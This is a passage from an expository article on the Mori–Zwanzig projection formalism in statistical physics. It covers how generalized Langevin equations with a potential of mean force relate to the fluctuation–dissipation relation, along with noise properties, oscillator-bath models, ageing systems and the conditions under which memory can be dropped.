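Modellers usually add the fluctuation–dissipation relation, which sets the time correlation of the noise F equal to k_BT K, where K is the memory kernel. This makes the equation convenient because a histogram of x gives the potential of mean force W, and a fit to simulation data gives K, which also fixes the strength of the noise. The force comes from Zwanzig's projection, while the linear memory and its noise relation come from Mori's. Researchers disagree about whether a single derivation can justify combining them.

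Glatzel and Schilling argue that in general none can. They obtain −W′ with Zwanzig's projection and then apply the same projection to the memory term. In terms of the functions fᵢ this term is

Σᵢ ∫₀ᵗ Kᵢ(t − s) fᵢ(x(s), x′(s)) ds,

which contains all powers and products of past positions and velocities. The popular equation keeps only the function proportional to velocity. Nothing guarantees that the discarded terms are small, because the sum is not an expansion in a small parameter. Even if the memory is very short, the friction it leaves can depend on position. They also fault two earlier derivations. Lange and Grubmüller (2006) switched from one projection to the other partway through, and Kinjo and Hyodo (2007) did so implicitly. Glatzel and Schilling conclude that the popular equation may still be a good approximation, but that it "needs to be tested case by case".

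They allow some exceptions. If x fluctuates only slightly about its mean, a linear memory is accurate, but so is a linear force. If W is quadratic, Mori's and Zwanzig's forces coincide. A further exception is a model in which the popular equation is exact for a potential of any shape. Harbich (2014), in *Projection Operator Techniques in Statistical Mechanics*, presents this model, which Zwanzig published in 1973. A particle of unit mass in a potential U(x) interacts with hidden oscillators, and the energy is

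H = ½v² + U(x) + Σⱼ [½pⱼ² + ½kⱼ(qⱼ − fⱼ(x))²],

where the fⱼ are now coupling functions. The hidden variables obey linear equations, so Zwanzig could solve for them and substitute, as in the two-variable example. If each coupling is a straight line, fⱼ(x) = cⱼx, the kernel is Σⱼ kⱼcⱼ² cos(√kⱼ τ), with no dependence on position. Integrating out the oscillators leaves U unchanged, so U is also the potential of mean force. If the couplings are curved, each term in the kernel acquires the factor fⱼ′(x(t − s)) fⱼ′(x(t)), and the memory depends on both the past and the present position. A nonlinear potential on its own is therefore compatible with linear memory. The difficulty comes from nonlinear coupling to the hidden variables.

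In 2022 Hadrien Vroylandt derived a nonlinear mean force with a linear, position-independent kernel for a much wider class of systems. His method, which Héry and colleagues set out in detail, uses two projections. The Dyson identity holds for any projection, so the one inside it need not be the one that made the first split. Using P₁ for the first split and P₂ in the identity gives

d/dt A(t) = e^(tL)P₁LA + ∫₀ᵗ e^((t−s)L) P₂LF(s) ds + F(t), with F(t) = e^(tQ₂L)Q₁LA.

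For the case where A is the velocity v, Vroylandt used as P₁ a projection onto functions of the form f(x) + g(x)v, where x is the position and f and g can be any functions. This projection gives the mean force. For P₂ he used Mori's projection, which makes the memory linear.

The drawback is in the noise. Mori's projection guarantees only that F(t) is uncorrelated with position and velocity themselves. F(t) may still be correlated with a nonlinear function of position, and the mean force is such a function. Jung and Jung (2026), in *Limits of the Non-Linear Generalized Langevin Equation*, give the resulting relation as

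k_BT K(t) = ⟨F(0)F(t)⟩ + ⟨−W′(x(0)) F(t)⟩.

The usual fluctuation–dissipation relation does not include the last term. Glatzel and Schilling objected to the mean force, the linear memory and the usual fluctuation–dissipation relation all holding together. Vroylandt's result is compatible with theirs because he kept the mean force and the linear memory but changed the fluctuation–dissipation relation.

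Other derivations change the memory instead. Vroylandt and Monmarché (2022), in *Position-dependent memory kernel in generalized Langevin equations*, keep the memory term linear in velocity but let its kernel depend on position. They also derive a fluctuation–dissipation theorem for this case. Héry and colleagues find that the theorem's simplest form, in which the kernel at each position is proportional to the noise correlation there, holds only under a further condition. Ayaz, Scalfi and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Langevin Equation with a Non-Linear Potential of Mean Force*, combine Mori's and Zwanzig's projections for a general system of interacting particles. Their equation contains the mean force and two memory terms. One is linear in past velocities, and the other is a generally nonlinear function of past positions that arises from correlations between the velocity and the noise.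 In their numerical example, the second memory term was present and the noise was not Gaussian.

Later work has mostly confirmed the conflict. Koch, Wasmer and Schilling (2025), in *Snap, Crackle, and Pop*, show that a mean force makes the noise correlation depend on the starting time as well as on the lag, even in equilibrium. The method in the 2026 journal version uses no projection operators, so the problem does not come from a particular choice of projection. Plyukhin (2025), in *Langevin equation with potential of mean force*, also finds that the popular equation holds only under special assumptions, which a linear version of his model satisfies. In general, the friction depends on position, and this dependence is related to the mean force, but he knows of no general formula for the relation.

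Héry and colleagues derive four exact equations for the same coordinate and find that the noise relation fails in general for all four. In their view, the relation never followed from the formalism, because it needs conditions on the noise that the projections do not supply. They therefore disagree with earlier authors, who attributed the failure to the shape of the potential.

How much the inconsistency matters depends on the system. Jung and Jung simulated a particle in an external potential, coupled by a spring to one hidden oscillator, and compared the full motion with the popular equation. The usual noise relation held when either the external force or the spring was linear and failed when both were nonlinear. They then adjusted the kernel step by step to reproduce the particle's velocity correlations. This worked for a potential barrier of 0.52 k_BT but failed at 1.02 k_BT, where the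 required kernel had negative strength at some frequencies, which no random force can have. Even at the lower barrier, the adjusted equation gave the wrong higher-order correlations. However, a single strongly nonlinear hidden oscillator is a severe test, and Jung and Jung note that the popular equation also works when the force from the hidden variables is the sum of many sufficiently independent nonlinear forces, as it may be for a large particle in a liquid.

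Two molecular tests show how much of the description can move into the noise. The dihedral angle of butane, a chain of four carbon atoms, measures the twist about the middle bond. In *Analysis and Simulation of Generalized Langevin Equations with Non-Gaussian Orthogonal Forces* (2025), Kiefer, Héry and colleagues simulated this angle and found Mori's linear equation numerically the most accurate, provided the noise had the correct distribution. They conclude that the statistics of the noise matter more than including the potential of mean force. Jung and Jung doubt that this generalises. When they fed recorded noise back into a reduced equation with a mean force, a system with a low barrier simply repeated its original trajectory, and one with a high barrier drifted away from the correct behaviour.

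Héry and colleagues studied the folding of the small protein villin, using as the coordinate the fraction of its native contacts (those present in the folded state). They fitted one equation with a constant mass and two in which the mass varied with the coordinate. All three gave nearly the same memory kernel. The noise was roughly Gaussian for the constant-mass equation and clearly non-Gaussian for the other two. Yet only the varying-mass equations reproduced the joint distribution of the coordinate and its velocity, so Gaussian noise is poor evidence that a reduced equation is right.

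None of these results gives a general threshold at which the popular equation becomes too inaccurate to use. In *How wrong is too wrong*, Mehrotra, Koch and Schilling (2026) take the conflict as established and study numerically how much the missing dependence on past positions matters.

### Projection as regression

Mori's formula is that of a least-squares fit, and a modeller with enough data can estimate its averages from recorded values. A linear regression then approximates Mori's projection, and a sufficiently flexible regression approximates Zwanzig's. *Kernel-based Prediction of Non-Markovian Time Series* (2020) makes the connection to Zwanzig's projection explicit. When P is the conditional expectation, projecting the equation removes the noise, and the projected equation's solution is the regression function that best predicts a later value from the initial one. The paper's test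 system is a chain of eight oscillators with the same kind of coupling as the model of Chorin and colleagues.

Yen Ting Lin and colleagues used regression as the projection. Their first method used Mori's linear projection, and their second allows nonlinear functions fitted to data (*Data-Driven Mori-Zwanzig*, 2023).

The construction is easiest to see with readings taken at regular intervals, x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, from many runs of the same system. First fit x₁ as a function M₀ of x₀. This is the Markovian part, and the remainder is x₁ − M₀(x₀). Applying the same function one step later leaves x₂ − M₀(x₁), and x₀ may help to predict this new remainder. Fit it as a function M₁ of x₀, which is the first memory term. Continuing in this way gives

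xₙ₊₁ = M₀(xₙ) + M₁(xₙ₋₁) + … + Mₙ(x₀) + noise,

where the noise is whatever the last fit misses. The equation is exact for any choice of fitted functions, because each remainder is defined by subtraction. Every fitted model thus has its own memory and noise.

The remainder has the properties of Mori–Zwanzig noise only if the fit behaves like a projection, which requires that fitting its output again changes nothing. Ordinary least squares meets this condition, but ridge regression, which shrinks the fitted coefficients to make them more stable, does not. In the correlated example above, a ridge penalty equal to the variance of x would halve the estimate of y from x/2 to x/4. The Markovian coefficient would become −0.5 instead of 0, and the remainder 2y − x/2 would still be correlated with x, so the present value of x would partly predict the supposed noise.

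According to *Mori-Zwanzig mode decomposition* (2023), the memory and noise operators depend not only on the projection but also on the chosen observables and the time step between readings. For the coupled oscillators, adding q₁³ to the variables in Mori's projection would let the Markovian term capture some of the curvature of the mean force, leaving less for memory and noise.

Memory can appear even when no variables are hidden. Suppose a single variable obeys x′ = −x³, with its starting value drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and unit variance. The present value of x determines its whole future. Zwanzig's projection gives −x³ with no memory or noise. Mori's gives the best linear fit, −3x, and puts the difference into the memory and noise terms. The noise starts at 3x − x³, and the memory kernel starts at 36. If x(0) = 0.5, the true initial rate of change is −0.125, which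 in Mori's equation is the sum of a Markovian term of −1.5 and a noise term of +1.375. A memory term extracted from data can therefore come from hidden variables, from a fit too simple for the variables already included, or from both.

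## What the noise term is and how it is tied to memory

The noise term F(t) = e^(tQL)QLA is a function of the system's full initial state, so someone who knew that state could compute F at every later time. As in the two-variable example, F looks random only because the observer knows just a probability distribution for the hidden part of the state, and each possible initial state gives its own curve F(t). Netz (2023), in *Derivation of the non-equilibrium generalized Langevin equation from a generic time-dependent Hamiltonian*, therefore calls it an approximation to treat F as a random force. Mori's equation is deterministic and works equally well backwards in time.

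Modellers usually replace F with a random process that has the same correlations. Schilling (2021), in *Coarse-Grained Modelling Out of Equilibrium*, treats this replacement as a separate step that needs justification. The resulting equation has a unique, stable solution only if the process and the kernel meet certain conditions, which physicists seldom check.

### What the derivation guarantees

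The derivation guarantees that PF(t) = 0, but what this means depends on the projection. With Zwanzig's projection, the average of F(t) is zero for every initial value of the resolved variables. Mori's only guarantees that F(t) is uncorrelated with those initial values, and that its mean is zero if the projection includes constants. Izvekov (2021), in *Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism*, describes this kind of orthogonality as a lack of linear correlation, which is much weaker than independence. For example, if x′ = −x³ and x is Gaussian with unit variance, the initial noise in Mori's equation is 3x − x³. This noise depends only on x, yet it is uncorrelated with x because the average of x(3x − x³) is 3 − 3 = 0.

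The derivation does not guarantee that the noise is white or Gaussian. For example, the noise term 2e^(−10t) y(0) is not white. Its values at different times are perfectly correlated, since any one of them determines all the others. The noise term 3x − x³ is not Gaussian.

The guarantee also covers only the initial values of the resolved variables. The noise acts on those variables, so their later values depend on it. In the two-variable example with uncorrelated starting values of unit variance, the average of F(t)x(t) is zero at time 0 and about 0.09 at time 0.1.

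### The fluctuation–dissipation relation

Mori's projection links the memory kernel to the noise if the starting distribution is invariant. The average of any observable g then stays constant, so ⟨Lg⟩ = 0. Since L consists of first derivatives, it obeys the product rule L(uv) = (Lu)v + u(Lv). Taking g = uv and averaging gives

⟨(Lu)v⟩ = −⟨u(Lv)⟩.

This property is the antisymmetry of L, and it depends on the invariance of the distribution. The rest of the derivation, which the lecture notes from NYU also give, takes three steps:

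- For one resolved variable A, Mori's projection turns the integrand of the memory term into PLF(s) = (⟨LF(s), A⟩/⟨A²⟩) A.
- By antisymmetry, ⟨LF(s), A⟩ = −⟨F(s), LA⟩.
- F(s) is uncorrelated with A, so only the part QLA of LA contributes to this average. That part is F(0), which leaves −⟨F(s)F(0)⟩.

The memory term is therefore −∫₀ᵗ K(s)A(t − s) ds, with

K(s) = ⟨F(s)F(0)⟩/⟨A²⟩.

This is the fluctuation–dissipation relation. Unlike in the two-variable example, the minus sign is now outside the kernel, so a positive K opposes A as friction does. If A is the velocity of a particle of mass m in thermal equilibrium, ⟨A²⟩ = k_BT/m. Multiplying the equation of motion by m then gives the more familiar form, in which the correlation of the random force is k_BT times the friction kernel.

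Antisymmetry also gives ⟨(LA)A⟩ = 0, so with a single resolved variable the Markovian term vanishes and all the damping comes from memory. The mean square of the noise stays constant for the same reason, since its rate of change is 2⟨F(LF)⟩ = 0. K(s) therefore decays because the noise at time s becomes less correlated with the noise at time zero, not because the noise gets smaller.

The relation does not require a large or fast set of hidden variables. Take x′ = ωy and y′ = −ωx, whose solutions move around a circle, and start x and y from independent Gaussian distributions of equal variance. This distribution is invariant. Hiding y gives

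x′(t) = −ω² ∫₀ᵗ x(s) ds + ωy(0).

The noise is a constant, the kernel is ω² at every lag, and the relation holds exactly, although nothing here resembles friction.

The derivation does not involve temperature. Mori's relation also holds for a system under a constant drive if the system has settled into an invariant distribution. Finding the relation in a recorded signal is evidence that the signal's statistics are steady, but not that the system is in thermal equilibrium.

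### A starting distribution that is not invariant

In the two-variable example every solution decays to zero, so no distribution with a spread in x can be invariant. With a starting correlation of 0.5, the kernel in the present sign convention is 8e^(−11s). The noise is 2e^(−11t) w(0), where w = y − x/2 has variance 1 − ¼ = ¾. Its correlation is therefore

⟨F(s)F(0)⟩ = 4 × ¾ × e^(−11s) = 3e^(−11s).

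Since x(0) has unit variance, the relation would require a kernel of amplitude 3, but the actual amplitude is 8. The missing 5 comes from the average that invariance would have set to zero. Without invariance, the product rule gives

K(s)⟨A²⟩ = ⟨F(s)F(0)⟩ − ⟨L(F(s)A)⟩.

At s = 0 the last average is the initial rate of change of ⟨2wx⟩. The product 2wx averages zero at the start because w is uncorrelated with x, and its average then falls at an initial rate of 5.

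With uncorrelated starting values the mismatch is worse. The kernel is −2e^(−10s) and the noise correlation is 4e^(−10s), so even the signs differ.

### A particle in a bath of oscillators

Zwanzig's 1973 model of a particle coupled to hidden oscillators, described earlier, is the standard model of a thermal environment. George Ford, Mark Kac and Peter Mazur had studied a version made entirely of oscillators in 1965. With linear coupling and the spring constants kⱼ written as ωⱼ², the energy is

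H = ½v² + U(x) + Σⱼ [½pⱼ² + ½ωⱼ²(qⱼ − cⱼx)²].

Each oscillator j has frequency ωⱼ, and its rest position cⱼx moves with the particle. The equations of motion are

v′ = −U′(x) + Σⱼ ωⱼ²cⱼ(qⱼ − cⱼx),

qⱼ″ = −ωⱼ²(qⱼ − cⱼx).

As in the two-variable example, treat x(t) as given and solve for the hidden variable:

qⱼ(t) = qⱼ(0) cos ωⱼt + pⱼ(0) sin(ωⱼt)/ωⱼ + ωⱼcⱼ ∫₀ᵗ sin(ωⱼ(t − s)) x(s) ds.

Integrating the last term by parts replaces the position x(s) with the velocity v(s):

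qⱼ(t) − cⱼx(t) = [qⱼ(0) − cⱼx(0)] cos ωⱼt + pⱼ(0) sin(ωⱼt)/ωⱼ − cⱼ ∫₀ᵗ cos(ωⱼ(t − s)) v(s) ds.

Substituting this into the particle's equation gives

v′(t) = −U′(x(t)) − ∫₀ᵗ K(t − s)v(s) ds + F(t),

where the kernel is a sum of cosines and the noise depends only on how the oscillators start relative to the particle:

K(τ) = Σⱼ ωⱼ²cⱼ² cos ωⱼτ,

F(t) = Σⱼ ωⱼ²cⱼ {[qⱼ(0) − cⱼx(0)] cos ωⱼt + pⱼ(0) sin(ωⱼt)/ωⱼ}.

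Now let the oscillators start in thermal equilibrium around the particle's initial position. Each displacement qⱼ(0) − cⱼx(0) is then Gaussian with mean zero and variance k_BT/ωⱼ², each momentum pⱼ(0) is Gaussian with mean zero and variance k_BT, and all of them are independent. In ⟨F(t)F(t′)⟩ only the squares survive:

⟨F(t)F(t′)⟩ = k_BT Σⱼ ωⱼ²cⱼ² [cos ωⱼt cos ωⱼt′ + sin ωⱼt sin ωⱼt′] = k_BT K(t − t′).

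Setting t′ = 0 gives ⟨F(t)F(0)⟩ = k_BT K(t). The noise is also exactly Gaussian, because it is a sum of Gaussian terms.

With one oscillator, the kernel is a single cosine that never decays, but with many frequencies the cosines drift out of phase and cancel. For example, if there are very many oscillators and the weights ωⱼ²cⱼ² are spread over frequency in proportion to a/(a² + ω²), the kernel becomes Ge^(−aτ), where G is the sum of the weights. In a finite bath the cancellation is temporary. If every frequency is a multiple of some δ, all the cosines return to 1 at τ = 2π/δ, so the kernel returns to its initial value, G.

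The mean of the noise depends on the oscillators' starting distribution. If the oscillators start centred on qⱼ = 0 regardless of where the particle is, the noise has mean −K(t)x(0), a force that depends on the particle's initial position. *Dynamics of glassy systems*, which derives the same kind of equation, removes such a term by assuming an equilibrium distribution shifted to match the particle's initial position.

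Even in this ideal bath, the noise is correlated with the particle's present position. Jung and Jung show why by integrating the memory force by parts. At long times, the memory force equals K(0) times the difference between a weighted average of the particle's past positions and its present position, so it acts like a spring pulling the particle toward that average. In a potential with one valley, the past average is usually nearer the bottom than the present position, so the memory force pulls inwards on average. The total force from the bath averages zero at each position, so the noise must push outwards by the same amount on average.

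### Leaving the noise out, or using the wrong noise

The noise F is uncorrelated with A(0), so it drops out of the equation for the correlation function ⟨A(t)A(0)⟩. A modeller who needs only the correlations, or the best linear prediction from a known starting value, can therefore use the equation without the noise.

A model with memory friction but no noise fails as a simulation of the system. A free particle slows down and stops, as if the temperature were zero. In a potential with two valleys, the particle comes to rest in one of them and stays there.

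Adding noise of the wrong kind gives the wrong temperature. For a free particle with the kernel Ge^(−aτ), the table compares the correct noise with three mistakes. In the last two rows, the white noise and the memoryless friction have the same total strength over all lags as the terms they replace.

| Friction | Noise | Long-run ⟨v²⟩ | Value if G = a² |
|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | Correlation k_BT Ge^(−aτ) | k_BT | k_BT |
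| With memory | None | 0 | 0 |
| With memory | White | k_BT (1 + G/a²) | 2k_BT |
| Memoryless | Correlation k_BT Ge^(−aτ) | k_BT/(1 + G/a²) | ½k_BT |

Combining white noise with memory friction overheats the particle because the noise contains fast kicks that the delayed friction is too slow to damp. Combining correlated noise with instant friction leaves the particle too cold. Both errors shrink when a² is much larger than G, that is, when the memory is short compared with the time over which the velocity changes.

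Noise with the correct autocorrelation may still not reproduce the original dynamics. Jung and Jung extracted the noise from their simulated particle by subtracting the external force and the memory force from the total force. The noise looked the same forwards and backwards in time when the spring to the hidden oscillator was linear, but not when it was nonlinear, even with no external potential. In the nonlinear case, the average noise following a given value differed from the average noise preceding it, although the total force from the oscillator showed no such asymmetry. They then fed the recorded noise back into the reduced equation in reverse order. Reversal leaves the distribution and autocorrelation of the noise unchanged, yet the velocity correlations deviated strongly from those in the original simulation. Gaussian noise with the correct autocorrelation is reversible by construction,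 so it cannot reproduce this asymmetry.

In another test they replaced the memory term with ordinary friction, using a friction constant that could take any value above a minimum. They recomputed the leftover force from the original simulation and fed it into the simplified equation. For a particle with no barrier in its potential, this reproduced the original motion, because the leftover force now contained everything the memory term had described. A recorded leftover force can therefore compensate for a poor simplified equation on the run it came from, but new runs still require new noise with the right statistics.

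Héry and colleagues find that, for equations with a nonlinear mean force and a linear memory, the usual relation between the noise and the memory holds if the noise averages to zero at every initial value of the coordinate.

### Driven and ageing systems

The oscillator model shows which kinds of driving affect the relation. Its derivation never used the form of U, so an experimenter can vary the particle's potential in time without changing K or F. Driving the bath is different. If a force hⱼ(t) acts on each oscillator, F gains the term

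Σⱼ ωⱼcⱼ ∫₀ᵗ sin(ωⱼ(t − s)) hⱼ(s) ds,

while K stays the same. The noise then has a part with no counterpart in the memory. If the oscillators instead start at a different temperature T′, the noise correlation becomes k_BT′K(t), whatever the particle's own state.

*Dynamics of glassy systems* likewise states that the relation applies to the environment and follows from assuming that the bath has equilibrated. This matters for glasses, which keep changing slowly long after cooling, so their properties depend on their age. A glass can age while an equilibrated bath around it supplies noise that obeys the relation. But if the hidden variables belong to the glass itself, they age too, and a projection built on an invariant distribution no longer applies.

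Meyer, Voigtmann and Schilling (2017), in *On the "generalized Generalized Langevin Equation"*, treat this case with a projection that changes over time. At each moment it uses averages over the distribution that the copies of the system have reached by then. For an equation started at time s, and with the minus sign again outside the kernel, the result is

A′(t) = Ω(t)A(t) − ∫ₛᵗ K(t, τ)A(τ) dτ + Fₛ(t).

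The kernel depends on both times separately, not only on the lag t − τ. A version of the relation survives:

K(t, τ) = ⟨F_τ(τ)F_τ(t)⟩/⟨A(τ)²⟩.

Here F_τ is the noise in an equation restarted at time τ. Each past moment therefore has its own noise, so the noise Fₛ in the equation above does not give the whole kernel. This is why Meyer and colleagues say their result resembles the equilibrium relation in mathematical structure but not in interpretation.

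In the two-variable example with starting correlation 0.5, let b(t) be the slope of the best linear guess of y from x at time t. With the changing projection, the Markovian coefficient is 2b(t) − 1, and the kernel at τ = t is 4⟨w²⟩/⟨x²⟩, where w = y − b(t)x. At time zero this kernel is 3, which matches the noise correlation. The fixed projection gave 8, and the remaining 5 now appears in the Markovian coefficient, which starts at 0 and initially falls at a rate of 5. As the fast part of the motion dies out, the coefficient tends to −0.783 and the kernel vanishes. The changing projection restores the relation between the kernel and the noise, but using it requires knowing how the distribution changes over time.

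Meyer and colleagues tested their equation on a two-dimensional simulation of a heavy particle among bath particles a thousand times lighter. The bath started far from equilibrium, with an empty circle around the heavy particle. The computed kernel changed shape as the bath filled the gap. The equation with the two-time kernel reproduced the initial plateau in the heavy particle's momentum correlation, which a memoryless equation did not. But their series for the kernel diverged at long lags, so they had to fit an exponential tail to reproduce the later decay.

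Researchers later looked for driven systems in which a simpler relation still holds. Izvekov keeps the projection fixed and lets an external potential vary in time. He finds that the memory is related to a noise force that depends on two times, and that this relation resembles the equilibrium one. In the short-memory version of his equation, the friction varies explicitly with time. His derivation excludes external forces that depend on momentum, such as magnetic ones, because they make the memory term too complicated to use.

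Netz considers a time-dependent force h(t) that acts on the resolved variable itself. He is concerned that many models of driven systems assume a violation of the fluctuation–dissipation relation without deriving it or showing that any physical system could behave that way. If the resolved variable is a Gaussian process, meaning that its values at any set of times have a joint Gaussian distribution, the equation keeps Mori's form, and the kernel is proportional to the autocorrelation of the total force, which combines F and h. Netz notes that the motion of living cells is Gaussian to high accuracy, so methods for extracting kernels from equilibrium data can also be used on cell data. For non-Gaussian variables, both the equation and the fluctuation–dissipation relation gain correction terms that depend on averages of products of three values of A, which a modeller can estimate from recorded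 data.

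## When memory can be dropped

Most equations of large-scale physics have no memory term. The Navier–Stokes equation, for example, gives the rate of change of a liquid's velocity field from the field's present value alone. The exact derivation normally produces a memory term, so anyone who uses such an equation needs a reason to expect that the past matters little.

### The Markovian approximation

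Take a linear memory term, ∫₀ᵗ K(s)A(t − s) ds, and suppose that K(s) dies out before A has changed much. Over the lags that matter, A(t − s) is close to A(t), which can come out of the integral. Once t exceeds the duration of the kernel, extending the upper limit to infinity adds almost nothing. The memory term becomes

A(t) ∫₀^∞ K(s) ds,

which depends only on the present.

The two-variable example allows an exact test. If the hidden variable decays at rate r, the equations are x′ = −x + 2y and y′ = x − ry. The kernel is 2e^(−rs), its integral is 2/r, and the approximation gives x′ = −(1 − 2/r)x. The exact slow decay rate comes from the root of λ² + (1 + r)λ + (r − 2) = 0 closer to zero. The table also shows the results of ignoring memory altogether and of a first correction that replaces x(t − s) with x(t) − s x′(t).

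| Decay rate r of y | Memory ignored | Markovian approximation | With first correction | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.784 | 0.783 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.273 | 0.268 |

The Markovian approximation overestimates the decay rate by 2% for r = 10 and by 24% for r = 3. The error is larger at r = 3 because the memory term cancels most of the direct damping, so a modest error in that term causes a large relative error in the net rate. The approximation underestimates the memory term by similar amounts in the two cases, 8% and 9%. The gap between the time scales doesn't explain the difference either, since the two decay rates of the full system differ by a factor of about 13 in one case and 14 in the other. The effect of the error in the rate accumulates over time. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0 with r = 3, the true value of x at time 10 is 0.054, and the approximation gives 0.036.

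Te Vrugt and Wittkowski derive the approximation by assuming that the resolved variables have small rates of change. The kernel is of second order in those rates, so the change in the resolved variables over the kernel's duration matters only at third order. To the same accuracy, the true evolution e^(tL) can replace the orthogonal dynamics inside the kernel, so the friction constant can be computed from an ordinary simulation.

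For a single resolved variable in an invariant distribution, this second replacement turns the integral of the kernel up to time t into −C′(t)/C(0), where C is the correlation function of A. If C decays at a slow rate γ after a brief transient, the integral rises to about γ, stays there for a while and then falls to zero. Integrating to infinity would therefore give zero friction. The upper limit has to lie on the plateau near γ, which exists only if the hidden motion is much faster than A.

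Without memory, a reduced equation can describe a one-way approach to equilibrium. Te Vrugt and Wittkowski report that the dissipative terms provably increase entropy if and only if the Markovian approximation holds. The proof also assumes that the unresolved part of the probability distribution vanishes in the distant past. If one instead assumed that it vanishes in the distant future, one could prove that entropy always decreases.

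Ignoring memory is cruder than replacing it with friction. Chorin and colleagues call the method that ignores it first-order optimal prediction. For their two coupled oscillators, this method predicts an oscillation that never decays, but the true average does decay because knowing where the first oscillator started becomes less useful over time. *Surrogate Trajectories Along Probability Flows* (2026) attributes the method's errors at later times to the assumption that conditional expectations computed at the start still apply at time t.

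### Limits in which the approximation becomes exact

Averaging theorems cover hidden variables that become ever faster. Let

x′ = f(x, y), y′ = g(x, y)/ε,

where ε is small. Suppose that, with x held fixed, y settles quickly into a single invariant distribution that varies smoothly with x. As ε tends to zero, x then follows x′ = f̄(x) over any fixed time interval, where f̄(x) is the average of f over that distribution. The memory and the noise both disappear in the limit. But the theorem covers only a fixed interval. If f̄ has two stable resting points, the averaged equation never moves x from one to the other, while at any small but non-zero ε fluctuations may eventually do so.

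With r = 10, the hidden variable in the example settles near x/10, and averaging gives x′ = −x + 0.2x = −0.8x, the same as the Markovian approximation. In the form above, the hidden variable's equation is y′ = (x/10 − y)/ε with ε = 0.1. When ε is reduced to 0.01, the exact decay rate is 0.798, so the error shrinks roughly in proportion to ε.

Homogenization applies when the fast force averages to zero and its effect appears only over longer times. The standard form is x′ = h(x)y/ε, where y fluctuates about zero and loses its correlation over a time ε². Suppose y is Gaussian with unit variance and correlation e^(−s/ε²). If h = 1, the correlation of the force has height 1/ε² and integral 1, so in the limit the force becomes white noise and x spreads as ⟨x²⟩ = 2t. If h varies with x, the limit also contains an average drift h(x)h′(x), because x moves slightly during each push. Replacing the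 force with independent kicks, each evaluated at the position where it begins, would miss this drift. The theorems require y to lose correlation fast enough for the integral of the correlation to converge, and under stronger conditions they extend to some deterministic, chaotic y.

In the weak-coupling limit, the resolved variable slows down while the hidden variables keep their speed. Memory requires coupling in both directions, so a coupling of strength g gives a kernel proportional to g². The resolved variable changes over times of order 1/g², which become long compared with the kernel's fixed duration as g shrinks. For example, let x′ = gy and y′ = −gx − y. The kernel is −g²e^(−s), and the Markovian approximation predicts a decay rate of g². At g = 0.3, the predicted rate is 0.09 and the exact rate is 0.1, an error of 10%. At g = 0.1, the error is 1%. Above g = 0.5, x oscillates, which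 no memoryless equation for x alone can reproduce. The limit also requires the hidden variables' correlations to decay fast enough to have a finite integral.

Some descriptions are exactly Markovian without any gap between time scales. Suppose a system jumps at random between three states, A, B₁ and B₂, and an observer sees both B₁ and B₂ as B. If both have a 20% chance of moving to A at each step, the observer's two-state description is exactly Markovian, however slowly the system switches between B₁ and B₂. Mathematicians call a system lumpable when all the hidden states behind a given reading give the same probabilities for the next reading. If the chances are instead 10% from B₁ and 30% from B₂, a long stay in B suggests the system is in B₁, so the past helps to predict the next step.

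For a deterministic system, the corresponding condition is that L turns every function of the resolved variables into another such function. Then QLA is zero, so both the memory and the noise vanish. In the example with r = 10, the variable u = x + 0.217y meets this condition because it satisfies u′ = −0.783u exactly. For r = 3, the variable is u = x + 0.732y, which satisfies u′ = −0.268u. Choosing u as the resolved variable therefore removes an error that seemed to come from the speed of the hidden variable.

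### Slow variables left out

If the observer hides the slow variable x and keeps y, with r = 10 again, the kernel is 2e^(−s) and the Markovian approximation gives y′ = −8y. Neither of the system's true decay rates, 0.783 and 10.217, is close to 8. Starting from y = 1 and x = 0, the true value of y at time 1 is 0.0105, about thirty times the predicted 0.0003, because y drives x at the start and x is driving y by then.

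The length of the memory can depend as much on how the resolved variable couples to the hidden ones as on how many hidden ones there are. Witteveen simulates a predator–prey model of about 500 species and follows the population of one. That population has a short memory if the species has the same kind of interaction with every other species, and a long memory if the signs of the interactions are random.

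Conserved quantities cause a more persistent problem. A fluid cannot destroy momentum, only spread it over a larger region, and a large region takes a long time to even out. Before the late 1960s, physicists generally expected the velocity correlation of a particle in a gas to decay exponentially. Berni Alder and Tom Wainwright simulated gases of hard disks and hard spheres and found a much slower decay. Dorfman, Kirkpatrick and Sengers (2015), in *Why Non-equilibrium is Different*, give the result for times between about 10 and 30 mean free times, where a mean free time is the average interval between a particle's collisions:

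⟨v(0)v(t)⟩/⟨v²⟩ ≈ α t^(−d/2),

where d is the number of dimensions. In three dimensions this falls by a factor of about five over that range. An exponential with a relaxation time of one mean free time would fall by a factor of about 500 million.

A short argument gives the exponent. The particle passes its initial momentum to the fluid around it, and viscosity spreads that momentum over a region whose width grows as √(νt), where ν is the viscosity divided by the density. The region's volume grows as (νt)^(d/2), so the fluid velocity inside it, which carries the particle along, falls as (νt)^(−d/2). The particle also wanders, so the full theory replaces ν by ν + D, where D is the diffusion coefficient. Dorfman and Cohen derived the same law by adding up sequences in which two particles collide, separate and later meet again because of collisions with others. Their result matched the simulations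 in both size and exponent.

The diffusion coefficient D is the time integral of the velocity correlation. In three dimensions the integral converges, but the part beyond a time T shrinks only as 1/√T, so reducing the neglected part tenfold takes a simulation a hundred times longer. A memoryless equation can still give the correct spread of particles at very long times, though it gives the wrong velocity correlations. In two dimensions the correlation decays as 1/t, so its integral grows without limit and no constant D exists. Lowe and Frenkel (1995), in *The super long-time decay of velocity fluctuations in a two-dimensional fluid*, simulated a particle for which this growing contribution outweighed the ordinary one even at short times. They found evidence of a further change in the decay at very long times, which theory predicts because the growing D alters the spreading that produces the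 tail.

Even if a modeller keeps the densities of mass, momentum and energy, Mori's projection leaves the products of these densities unresolved. These products are also slow, so they remain in the memory term and can give it long tails unless the modeller adds them to the resolved variables.

### Systems without a gap, and the t-model

In turbulence, no choice of cut-off separates fast variables from slow ones. A turbulent flow contains eddies of many sizes, and in Kolmogorov's classical theory an eddy of size ℓ lasts for a time proportional to ℓ^(2/3). If a simulation resolves eddies down to some size, an unresolved eddy half that size lasts 63% as long as the smallest resolved one. This ratio is the same wherever the cut-off lies within this range of sizes. Schilling notes that a gap between scales is often missing in materials modelling too.

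In 2002 Chorin, Hald and Kupferman, in *Optimal prediction with memory*, developed a method for such problems. One of its approximations, now known as the t-model, assumes the opposite of short memory. If the whole integrand of the memory term barely changes between lag zero and lag t, the integral is about t times its value at lag zero:

∫₀ᵗ e^((t−s)L) PLF(s) ds ≈ t e^(tL) PLQLA.

The right-hand side needs no orthogonal dynamics. For the two coupled oscillators, a calculation with the force and friction found earlier gives

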